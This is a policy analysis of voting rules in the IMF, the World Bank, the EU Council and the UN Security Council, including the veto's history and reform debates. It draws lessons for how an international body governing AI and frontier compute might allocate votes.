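Members postponed the harder question of redistribution to the seventeenth review, which is due to end in 2028. In 2024 they promised to develop possible approaches by June 2025. Ministers later moved the date to spring 2026 and reduced the task to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC Chair Statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025*, 2025).

The result was the eight-paragraph Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed on 17 April 2026 and called a milestone (IMF, 2026). Under the principles, members commit to adjusting quota shares to better reflect each economy's relative position, protecting the shares of the poorest members, and avoiding "excessive change" in any single review. Members did not say how much change would be excessive, or which economies should lose share. They noted that "views differ" on whether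 the 2008 formula still meets its own criteria, and agreed to work on a new one.

Bessent also backed a new formula at the annual meetings in Bangkok in October, but members disagree about what it should be. The United States would gain from more weight on GDP at market exchange rates, and India from more weight on GDP at purchasing power parity. Changing the formula requires 85 per cent of the votes, according to Boston University (2025), so the United States can block any version that threatens its veto.

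Bessent also said that the IMF had sufficient resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. If members accept this, they will have fewer chances to redistribute quotas, since quota shares mostly change when the total grows. The timetable is also uncertain. The Bretton Woods Project expects the seventeenth review to remain open until Congress approves the quota increase from the sixteenth.

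### Constituencies on the Executive Board

The governors meet about once a year and have delegated most decisions to the Executive Board, which has 25 directors. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each elect their own director. The remaining members form groups called constituencies, and each group elects one director for a two-year term.

A director must cast all of a constituency's votes as a block. India shares a director with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. Together they have about 3.05 per cent of all votes, and India holds more than four fifths of that share, so it can always choose the director. Nauru belongs to a constituency of 15 members with about 3.8 per cent of all votes. Australia and South Korea together hold about four fifths of the constituency's votes, and Nauru holds less than 1 per cent of them.

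If Nauru opposes a decision that its director supports, its 1,480 votes still count in favour. Directors are IMF officials and have no legal duty to follow any member's instructions, although in practice they consult their governments. A small member may still gain, because it can persuade a director who casts 3.8 per cent of the votes, whereas its own 0.03 per cent would attract little attention.

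In November 2024 the Board added a 25th seat, the third for sub-Saharan Africa. This gave African members another speaker and more staff, and left each director with fewer countries to represent. Their total vote did not change, because three directors now divide the votes that two cast before. The Board decides mainly by consensus, so another director may have some value in discussion, but adds nothing if the chair counts the likely votes.

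### Shares in the World Bank

The World Bank's original lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, uses shares in place of quotas. A member has one vote for each share it owns, plus an equal part of the basic votes, which make up 5.55 per cent of the total. The United States has almost 16 per cent of the votes, so it can also veto amendments to the Bank's Articles, which need 85 per cent.

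Shareholders pay for only a small part of their shares in cash. The rest is a guarantee that the Bank can call on if it cannot repay its own debts, which lets it borrow cheaply on bond markets and lend the money on. Votes in the Bank therefore reflect a promise to bear losses more than money already paid. The International Development Association, the arm that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, counts votes separately.

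A three-quarters majority can increase the Bank's capital, so the United States cannot block an increase alone. But when the Bank issues new shares, each member has a right to buy enough to keep its existing percentage of the total. Members can change how shares are distributed only if some of them give up this right or do not use it.

The Bank's members review shareholdings every five years. Since 2016 they have used a formula to guide these reviews. It gives 80 per cent of the weight to GDP and 20 per cent to contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for poor countries. The IMF's formula does not count contributions of this kind.

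The World Bank's latest shareholding review, which began in 2025, was meant to achieve equitable representation. The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) found that earlier reviews had achieved little, and contrasted the Bank's technical adjustments with critics' calls for structural reform. A document that ministers discussed in April 2026 reported that, as in 2020, there was too little support for issuing new shares, and pointed to the next review in 2030. Existing voting weights will therefore stay broadly as they are, much as critics had feared.

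### The creditors' case

The main argument for weighted votes is that lenders bear the risk. If borrowers had a majority, they could approve large loans to themselves on easy terms. According to this argument, creditors would expect that and refuse to contribute. There would then be no fund, and borrowers would be worse off than under a rule that favours creditors.

One provision applies this reasoning directly by adjusting members' quota-based votes for their current lending and borrowing. When members vote on whether to waive the conditions for using the IMF's money, or to bar a member from using it, a creditor gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that others have drawn, and a borrower loses votes at the same rate.

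American politics somewhat supports the argument. Congress withheld money from the UN, where the United States had one vote, and has been slow to enlarge the IMF even though the United States has a veto there. The Bretton Woods Committee, which supports the IMF and the World Bank, emphasizes in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, its explanation of the budget request, that the United States would keep its veto and that no other country would gain relative power. A quota increase that reduced American influence would presumably be harder to get through Congress.

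But governments also lend to the IMF without receiving votes in return. The IMF has bilateral borrowing agreements with 42 creditors for SDR 141 billion, about 30 per cent of total quotas. This suggests that creditors want safeguards in general, and that votes in proportion to money are only one way to provide them. The evidence is not decisive, because many of the lenders already have large quotas and influence over how the IMF uses the money.

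Creditors also risk less than their quotas suggest. Members can count part of what they pay in as their own reserves, borrowers pay interest, and governments in crisis generally repay the IMF before other creditors. For an AI body, the argument for giving creditors more votes would be strongest if members pooled money or computing capacity. If the body's main task were to regulate frontier compute, it would be regulating the states that host the compute, and a voting rule that favoured those states would protect them from regulation.

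### Borrowers and the locked distribution

Borrowers object that they bear the consequences of decisions they barely influence. Ethiopia, for example, has been borrowing under a four-year IMF programme while holding 0.09 per cent of the votes. IMF loans usually come with conditions on taxes, spending or exchange rates, and these affect far more people in the borrowing country than in the creditor countries. The borrowers' objection is also based on stake, if stake means how much a decision affects a member rather than how much the member contributes.

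Defenders of the rule can answer that no government has to accept a loan. That argument is weaker in a crisis, when a government that cannot pay for imports has poor alternatives, while creditors can refuse a programme with little immediate harm to themselves. Formal consent therefore doesn't show that the borrower had much say over the terms.

Other critics accept that votes should follow economic weight but complain that they no longer do. According to Boston University, the Group of 24, which represents developing countries in the two institutions, said in 2024 that these countries' underrepresentation undermined the IMF's legitimacy. That year, ministers from the whole membership acknowledged the "urgency and importance" of realignment. *A Crisis of Global Governance* (Muthayan and Ramburuth, 2026) goes further and argues that the institutions cannot claim universal legitimacy while they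 mainly reflect the priorities of the most powerful states. Updating the weights would satisfy the first complaint but not necessarily this one, since China and other big emerging economies would gain the most, and Nauru and Ethiopia would gain little.

The underlying problem is that members with too much weight must agree to lose it. Some commodity organizations avoid this by recalculating votes automatically. Under the International Coffee Agreement, votes change every year with each member's average trade over the previous four years. The founders of an AI body could adopt a similar clause for compute or GDP, but they would have to do so at the start, before any state had a large share of votes to defend. The compute hosts would also have to accept that their influence might shrink.

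## Double majorities of states and population in the European Union

Voting weights in the IMF lag behind changes in the world economy. The Council of the European Union (EU), in which ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, has largely avoided this problem. Most of its decisions require a double majority, which means they must pass both a count by state and a count by population, and it updates the population figures every January. Germany and Malta each count as one state, but Germany has about 145 times as much weight as Malta in the population count.

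### Two thresholds and a four-state clause

Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union defines the "qualified majority" that the Council normally needs. At least 55 per cent of the members must vote in favour, which currently means 15 of 27, and those members must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Based on the 2026 figures in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), that is 293.9 million people out of 452.2 million.

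Opponents can block a proposal by their number or by their population. Thirteen states are enough, however few people they have, because only 14 remain, one fewer than a proposal needs. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can also block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, whereas in the General Assembly abstaining makes it easier for a proposal to pass.

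The table applies the rule to five possible coalitions, using the 2026 figures.

| Members in favour | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 most populous | 14 | 90.4% | Fails: too few states |
| The 15 least populous | 15 | 13.7% | Fails: too few people |
| All except Germany, France, Italy and Spain | 23 | 42.3% | Fails: too few people |
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes: only three states oppose |
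| All except Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Fails: too few people |

Germany, France and Italy have 46.8 per cent of the EU's population, yet the other 24 members can pass a law that all three oppose. The law would fail if Malta, with 0.13 per cent of the population, also opposed it. Large states that want to block a law therefore have a reason to seek support from small ones.

In *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) found that the four-state clause changed the result for only 10 of the roughly 268 million possible coalitions in the EU of 28 members. On the 2026 figures the number is 20, because the departure of the United Kingdom raised every other member's share of the population. Kirsch and colleagues call the clause's effect negligible, but their count treats all coalitions as equally likely. One of the 20 cases is the three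 largest states voting together against all the others, which is a realistic possibility.

These thresholds apply to proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from the High Representative, who conducts its foreign policy. For any other proposal, at least 72 per cent of the members, or 20 of 27, must vote in favour, while the population threshold stays at 65 per cent. Any eight states can then block a proposal, even the eight least populous, which together have 3.2 per cent of the EU's population. The higher threshold makes sense if small states expect the Commission to consider their interests when it drafts a law, but expect less consideration from a group of governments.

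### Subjects that still need unanimity

The Council adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation by qualified majority. For the subjects that governments consider most sensitive, every member still has a veto. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* lists them:

- most foreign and security policy
- the admission of new members
- the EU's sources of revenue and its long-term budget
- the harmonization of indirect taxes and of social security
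- new rights for EU citizens
- some matters of justice and policing, such as family law and operational police cooperation

The Council also needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes. When unanimity is required, an abstention does not block a decision, so a government with doubts can let it pass without supporting it.

The EU is therefore weaker evidence for a double majority in an AI body than it first seems. Its members accept the rule for product standards and farm subsidies, but even after decades of integration they have mostly kept their vetoes over security. Governments may well see frontier AI as a security matter.

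### The bargained weights that came before

Until 2014 the Council used weighted votes negotiated by governments. In the original Community of six, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Small states had more votes per person than large ones, and as more small states joined, the large states' share of the votes fell further behind their share of the population. Germany gained 16 million people through reunification in 1990 but no extra votes.

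*Justifying Inequality as Equality* (Peters, 2020) traces how the rule changed. During negotiations in 2000, German officials pointed out that their country had 10 votes, while ten smaller states with the same total population had 34. After the planned eastern enlargement, 17 states with the same total population as Germany would have 57 votes.

The Treaty of Nice, which governments agreed that December, did little to satisfy them. It kept weighted votes and added two tests. A decision needed about 72 per cent of the weighted votes, a majority of the states, and 62 per cent of the population. From November 2004 the vote threshold was 232 of 321, according to vLex's *Council of Ministers*. The new weights reflected bargaining more than population. Poland received 27 votes and Germany 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people.

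A convention of parliamentarians and government representatives then proposed to abolish the weights and require only a majority of states with a majority of the population. Governments raised the thresholds to 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of the population and put them in a constitutional treaty, which French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005. During negotiations on its replacement, the Treaty of Lisbon, Poland fought to keep the Nice rule but won only a delay. The double majority took effect in November 2014, and until the end of March 2017 any member could still ask for a vote under the old rule.

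### How Germany argued for more weight

Germany gained more than any other member from the change, so its governments had to explain why this was fair. Peters examined 73 German speeches and official documents from 1995 to 2008 and found 102 justifications for changing the voting rule. Of these, 58 appealed to equality or democracy, 30 to efficiency and 9 to fairness between large and small states. Only five mentioned German interests or power, even though most of the speeches were given to German audiences, who might have welcomed the extra influence.

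The argument from equality began with the claim that the EU is a union of both states and citizens. In a democracy, equals decide by majority, so a decision should need a majority of states and a majority of citizens, with every state and every citizen counting the same. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister, made this case to the German parliament in January 2001, soon after the Nice summit. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder later openly acknowledged to parliament that the rule would strengthen Germany's position.

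Efficiency was a weaker argument for this rule. German ministers said that a double majority would make decisions harder to block, but Peters observes that this depends on how high the threshold is. A simple majority with one vote per state would make decisions even easier.

Opponents found the argument from equality hard to answer. French ministers invoked the lasting equality between France and Germany that the founding treaties had established after the Second World War. The Polish government argued that Poland would have had 66 million people without its wartime losses, and that it should have votes to match. By the end, even opponents of the rule were relying partly on Germany's premise that votes should follow population. Peters does not claim that the German case caused governments to adopt the rule.

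The argument for the double majority is incomplete because citizens do not vote in the Council. The German government casts one vote, which counts for all 83.5 million inhabitants in the population tally, including those who voted for the opposition. States are equal in one count and people in the other, but the same governments vote in both, so the combined rule favours Germany over France, although the two had equal votes under the old system. Some mathematicians also argue that equal influence for citizens requires weights based on the square root of population, which would suit medium-sized states better.

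### Enlargement and the proposals of 2025–26

Nine countries are now candidates to join the EU, and each new member would change the counts of both states and population. With 28 members, 55 per cent would mean 16 states. In *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), a resolution adopted in October, the European Parliament called for a new definition of the qualified majority, with a better balance between larger and smaller countries and higher thresholds for the most sensitive decisions. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that this would require a change to the treaties.

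The Commission has focused instead on extending the existing rule to more subjects. The treaties contain "passerelle" clauses, which let governments replace unanimity with a qualified majority without a full treaty revision. But governments must agree unanimously to use these clauses, and they did not act on the Commission's 2018 and 2019 proposals.

The Commission tried again on 6 October 2026, when it proposed majority voting on sanctions, other areas of foreign policy, human rights, measures against tax fraud and intermediate steps in accession talks, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026). Admitting a new member would still need unanimity, and an "emergency brake" would protect a state's essential interests. The proposal would not change the 55 and 65 per cent thresholds.

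Diplomats told Euronews that governments were unlikely to agree (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc*, 2026). Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, had likewise found no consensus among members on more majority voting. Governments that want to act despite a veto can sometimes do so as a smaller group, using a procedure called enhanced cooperation. They did this for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, Agence Europe reported in *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European Treaties*. Being able to proceed without the objector gives the majority an outside option, which makes a veto less valuable.

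The Commission also proposed that future accession treaties could include a safeguard clause, lasting 15 years, for use against new members that seriously breach EU values. The EU can already suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but the procedure is hard to complete because the other governments must unanimously find a serious and persistent breach. In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, Spieker (2026) objects that the new clauses would cover much more than Article 7, have much lower thresholds, and apply only to new members. Spieker argues that this violates the equality of states and the equality of citizens that underlies it. The objection fits the German argument well, because if the Council counts citizens through their government, suspending that government's vote also removes its citizens from the count.

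By the end of October, member states had begun discussing the safeguard clauses, especially for Montenegro, and the Commission had circulated draft legal texts, according to The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). Existing members can demand such terms because they must all consent before a candidate can join.

### Why the rule would work differently worldwide

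The idea that an organization consists of both states and citizens is more convincing in the EU than in a world body. EU citizens elect the European Parliament directly, and most EU laws need its approval as well as the Council's. So an opposition voter whose government supports a law in the Council can still have a representative who votes against it. In a world body without a parliament, only the government would vote on that person's behalf.

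EU members also share a body of law, and the Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice for breaking it. A government that loses a vote can therefore expect the winners to be bound by the same law. Candidates for membership must meet democratic standards, even if members sometimes fall short of them later. A worldwide population count would credit every government with its whole population, whether or not it had ever held a free election, which would be hard to defend as equality between citizens.

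Populations also vary far more worldwide than in the EU: India has about 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. India and China together have around 2.9 billion people, about 35 per cent of humanity, which is similar to Germany and France's combined share of the EU's population, almost 34 per cent. The next most populous states differ more. Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania have 36.5 per cent of the EU's population and can block a proposal without Germany or France. On Worldometer's figures for 2026, it would take about 20 of the next most populous states to block a worldwide decision without India or China, while India and China would need only two allies of modest size to block one.

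If the UN's 193 members adopted the EU's thresholds, a decision would need the support of 107 states with about 5.4 billion people. The 87 least populous members, with less than 3.4 per cent of the world's population, could block it by voting together. The United States, with about 4 per cent, would have little weight in either count. A compute host with so little weight would have a strong reason to stay out of an AI body or to demand a veto before joining.

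Population is still relevant. O'Neill and Peleg point out that a typical international decision affects a populous state more because more people live with the consequences. But a population count alone would not bring in the states that pay for an organization or control what it regulates.

### Count and account

O'Neill and Peleg propose a double majority rule, called "count and account", that can weight members by their financial contributions. An organization first counts the members in favour of a motion, then adds up their weights. The weights can also be based on population or some other measure that members have agreed on. To pass, the motion needs more than half of the members and more than half of the total weight.

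The rule comes from a dispute in seventeenth-century Moravia. In the town of Kremsier, 40 of the 45 members of the Jewish congregation voted for one candidate for shamash, a synagogue official. The other five, a rich man with his two sons and two sons-in-law, paid 60 per cent of the tithes. By custom, a candidate needed a majority of both people and money. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld the custom, arguing that those who would pay more for the official deserved a greater say. He then found that the popular candidate had won anyway, because part of the salary would come from a separate fund to which the poorer members had given more than their usual share.

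A country can represent states and people separately in two legislative chambers. O'Neill and Peleg argue that two chambers would be pointless in an international organization, because each government's delegates would vote the same way in both. The nearest equivalent is to count each vote twice, once equally and once by population. They also expect founders to agree on this rule easily, since one half is an obvious threshold, whereas the Nice weights and the IMF's basic votes had no natural level. The equal count also keeps members' equal standing visible, which a single weighted total would not.

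Their calculations and their studies of UN roll calls suggest that the rule would block only slightly more motions than a simple majority of states. However, most of those roll calls were on non-binding resolutions, and large contributors might vote differently if the decisions cost them money. Existing organizations with similar rules have required larger majorities. The OPEC Special Fund, which oil exporters set up in 1976 to finance development elsewhere, required the support of two thirds of its members, with 70 per cent of the contributions, and the Global Environment Facility also sets both thresholds above one half.

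The founders of an AI body would still have to decide what the account should measure. Budget contributions, GDP and frontier compute would each favour different states, so states would bargain over the measure instead of the thresholds. If the founders chose compute and one state hosted more than half of it, that state could block every decision alone, much as the rich family in Kremsier could outweigh the other 40 members. A clause like the EU's, which requires at least four opponents to block a decision, would remove this veto but might also remove that state's reason to join.

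## The Security Council veto

The EU's four-state clause keeps a powerful member from blocking a decision alone, but the UN's founders let each of the Security Council's five permanent members do so: China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten members that the General Assembly elects have no veto. The voting rule matters more in the Council than in the Assembly because the Council can impose sanctions and authorize force, and its decisions bind every UN member.

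### Article 27

Article 27 of the Charter gives each of the 15 members one vote. A procedural decision needs any nine votes, while a decision on "all other matters" needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (United Nations, *Vote and Majority Required*). A substantive proposal therefore fails if one permanent member votes against it or if any seven members withhold their support. For example, a Russian draft of 30 October 2026 got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*), so the United States did not have to veto it.

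Read literally, Article 27 requires all five permanent members to vote in favour. In practice the Council has never treated a voluntary abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore show displeasure by abstaining, without blocking the decision. In January 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit*, published on a website about Council procedure, notes that this had happened only three times before.

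On procedural matters, a permanent member's negative vote counts like any other, so the five cannot veto the agenda, for example (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Working Methods*, 2024). But members may disagree about whether a question is procedural, and the powers that sponsored the UN's founding conference declared in 1945 that this preliminary question was itself subject to the veto. A permanent member could then veto twice, first to have the matter treated as substantive and then to defeat it. This is usually called the "double veto", as the UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) notes.

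Each permanent member can also block the removal of its own veto, because Article 108 requires all five to ratify any amendment to the Charter. Unlike the American veto at the IMF, which depends on a share of the votes that could in principle shrink, the Security Council veto belongs to five states named in the Charter and does not depend on their wealth, population or military strength.

### Yalta and San Francisco

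Any member of the League of Nations Council could block its decisions, and the United States never joined the League. The UN's planners wanted to avoid both problems. They expected a veto for the major powers alone to cause less deadlock than unanimity and to give those powers a reason to take part, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by the research organization Security Council Report.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the formula at Yalta in February 1945. The Soviet Union had earlier insisted on keeping its veto even in disputes it was party to. Under the compromise, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but it can still veto sanctions or force.

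At the 1945 San Francisco conference, smaller states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality, and that a fixed list of permanent members would keep the UN from adapting as power shifted. Many also wanted to exempt decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He tore up his copy of the draft as he finished. The sponsoring powers argued that nobody could expect them to act on matters of peace "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

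The great powers argued that if the Council ordered force against one of them, other members would have to fight that power, which is the kind of war the founders wanted to prevent. The powers could also refuse to join without a veto. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and Connally chaired the Senate committee that would examine the Charter, so his threat was credible.

These arguments justify a narrower veto than the five permanent members obtained. The veto also covers admitting members and nominating a Secretary-General, neither of which risks a war. The sponsors replied, in a statement reprinted in an early United Nations survey of Council practice, that even modest steps could start a chain of events ending in enforcement. That may be true of an investigation into a border clash, but it is hard to see how it applies to a membership application.

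Supporters of the veto have also claimed that special rights carry special duties. A 2015 declaration by France and Mexico calls the veto "not a privilege, but an international responsibility". The five permanent members do pay towards peacekeeping at a higher rate than towards the UN's regular budget, because of their special responsibility for peace. But the only explicit duty that Article 27 places on their voting is to abstain when they are party to a dispute, and they have mostly ignored it.

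### The record since 1946

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. China and Russia each cast another in September, and Russia cast one in October, bringing the total to at least 323. The overview leaves out two vetoes from private meetings on choosing the Secretary-General, because the official record does not identify who cast them.

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–October 2026 | Total | On membership applications |
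|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 | 60 |

The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes, when the United States and its allies had a majority in the General Assembly. About a third of all Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applications for UN membership, many from states that would have enlarged that majority. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970, after decolonization had changed the Assembly's membership. Since then it has used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined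 the United States in blocking a resolution that criticized the US invasion of Panama.

The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, at ten. Vetoes then became more frequent, especially over Syria. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. China has cast all of its vetoes since 2007 jointly with Russia. In 2024, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most in a year since 1986. The subjects included Gaza, Sudan and North Korea.

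The vetoes of autumn 2026 were unusual because they ended existing arrangements. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that on 17 September China and Russia vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 members voted in favour. The panel's mandate was due to run out nine days later. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have kept the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara until April and then replaced it with a political mission. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three votes. The mandate expired the next day, sooner than either side had proposed. A veto normally protects existing arrangements, but when a mandate has an expiry date, a member with a veto can end it by blocking its renewal. If an AI body's inspectors needed periodic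 renewal, any member with a veto could end their mandate in the same way.

### A list fixed in 1945

The most familiar objection is that the five permanent members were the victors of 1945 and do not represent today's world. They do not include any African or Latin American state, or India, the most populous state. Two seats have changed hands without an amendment, but neither change brought in a new country. The People's Republic of China replaced the government in Taiwan in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

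The best reply to the objection that the veto holders are unrepresentative is that the veto exists to keep the Council from ordering a war it cannot win. On this view, the holders should be the states it could not defeat, whether or not they are typical of the membership. The United States, China and Russia plainly still qualify. If Britain and France qualify because they have nuclear weapons, so does India. The reply therefore supports having a veto better than it supports the current list of holders. A veto for the leading AI powers would have the same problem, probably much sooner, because the ranking of compute hosts can change quickly.

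### Shielding oneself and one's allies

On 25 February 2022, the day after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion. The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain was supposed to limit such vetoes. According to Security Council Report, members observed it in eight recorded cases between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. The rule does not cover coercive measures, nobody has defined a "party to a dispute", and drafts often do not make clear which chapter of the Charter they fall under. When Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the rule. The other permanent members may have stayed silent to protect their own freedom to vote in such cases.

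Defenders can answer that this is how the veto's founders intended it to work. A Council resolution would not have driven Russia out of Ukraine, and trying to enforce one could have led to a war between nuclear powers. This argument is persuasive about the use of force, but much less so about a resolution that only deplores an invasion. It also does not explain why a permanent member should be able to protect an ally that has no nuclear weapons.

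Defenders need a different argument for vetoes that protect allies, which is that the veto restrains other powers from intervening. Russia and China made this argument after they vetoed a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April 2026, during the war that American and Israeli strikes on Iran had started. In the Assembly debate transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), Russia argued that the draft's vague wording could have licensed further attacks on Iran, and cited the broad reading of the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya. Both governments pointed out that a ceasefire had followed soon after the vote. That sequence does not prove that the veto helped, but the concern about vague authorizations is serious, and without a veto Russia and China would have had no formal way to act on it.

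### Proposals that never reach a vote

Counts of vetoes miss the drafts that sponsors withdraw or weaken because they expect a veto. In May 2026 a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz had about 138 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the draft never came to a vote because China and Russia had objected and would probably have vetoed it. In the first half of 2026 the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, the occupied Palestinian territory, Myanmar or Sudan.

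The same effect is unusually clear in the choice of Secretary-General, because the Council takes informal polls before it votes. In the tenth poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two permanent members opposed her. A month before António Guterres's term was due to end, the Council had not agreed on a successor.

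Russia replies in Assembly debates on the veto that the right to block should force members to compromise. Sometimes it does. After Russia vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022, the Council agreed on another text within days. The first version of the April draft on Hormuz would have authorized "all necessary means", but its sponsors diluted it repeatedly after opposition from France as well as Russia and China, according to Arab News' *Russia, China veto Security Council resolution on protecting Strait of Hormuz shipping*. People who feared a wider war would consider the weaker text an improvement. But the concessions go mainly to states that can block, and in this case Russia and China vetoed the draft anyway. Nobody knows how often veto threats lead to a better text and how often they lead to none, because most abandoned drafts leave no public record.

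### Debates and pledges

Article 108 rules out abolishing the veto without its holders' consent, so other members have tried to work around the veto or make it more embarrassing to use. Under the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, the Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly by a procedural vote, which no member can veto, and has done so eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022. The Assembly's recommendations are sometimes acted on. For example, six months after it recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, the Council of Europe, a separate organization, set one up.

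Resolution 76/262 requires the General Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. Liechtenstein proposed the resolution, France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The state that cast the veto may speak first in the debate. It does not have to explain its veto, but as of March 2026 every vetoing state had done so.

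The Assembly held its 21st such meeting in April 2026. It met again in October over the Iran panel, when its president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). A debate on the Western Sahara veto opened on 10 November and was due to resume on the 23rd, according to the advocacy site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental (*Sáhara Occidental*, 2026).

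There is little evidence that the debates deter vetoes. Vetoes peaked in 2024, two years after the resolution. The five permanent members cast fewer in 2025 and 2026, but sponsors had also stopped bringing drafts on the most divisive wars, so the decline is weak evidence of restraint. The debates do oblige governments to defend a veto before states that have none, which has some value even if it does not change their votes.

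Among the permanent members, voluntary pledges to limit the veto have attracted only those that use it least. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have supported the proposal. A code of conduct launched the same year by a group of smaller states, and now supported by 130 member states, commits every signatory not to vote against credible action to stop such crimes. France supports both texts and Britain supports the code, but neither country has cast a veto since 1989. The United States, Russia and China have cast all the vetoes since then, and they support neither text.

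### The enlargement talks

Governments have been negotiating in the Assembly over a larger Council since 2009. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly again carried the talks over to its next session (Xinhua, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*, 2026). *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations* (Pandey, 2026) reports India's complaint that 17 rounds had produced no concrete outcome.

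The disagreement is partly about procedure. India wants negotiations on a written text with a deadline. In October, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, rejected both until members reach a clear consensus and insisted on settling all the issues as one package (Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) carries his speech). If the talks can't advance without consensus, any determined group can stall them. India complained that month of a "disguised, de facto veto" on reform, as IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports.

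Whether new permanent members should have a veto is also one of the hardest questions of substance. Press Trust of India's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026) reports India's view that permanent members without a veto would have a lower rank. India's view is consistent with sovereign equality among permanent members, but more vetoes would make the Council easier to block. Suppose each permanent member vetoed one proposal in ten, independently of the others. About 59 per cent of proposals would avoid a veto with five permanent members, and about 31 per cent with eleven. The real effect would be smaller if the new members tended to veto the same drafts as the old ones. Still, making the Council more representative in this way would probably make it less able to act.

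### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed to suspend the Security Council veto for one technology, atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. His plan drew on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the American government that spring. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that the Council's five permanent members be unable to veto them, though he left the veto in place on all other subjects. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission. With a veto, a permanent member could build bombs in secret and, once inspectors caught it, block its own punishment.

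The Soviet Union objected to this clause because most members of the Commission and of the Council sided with the United States. When the Commission voted on Baruch's proposals that December, ten members supported them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without a veto, such a majority could have ordered sanctions or even war against the Soviet Union and described this as law enforcement.

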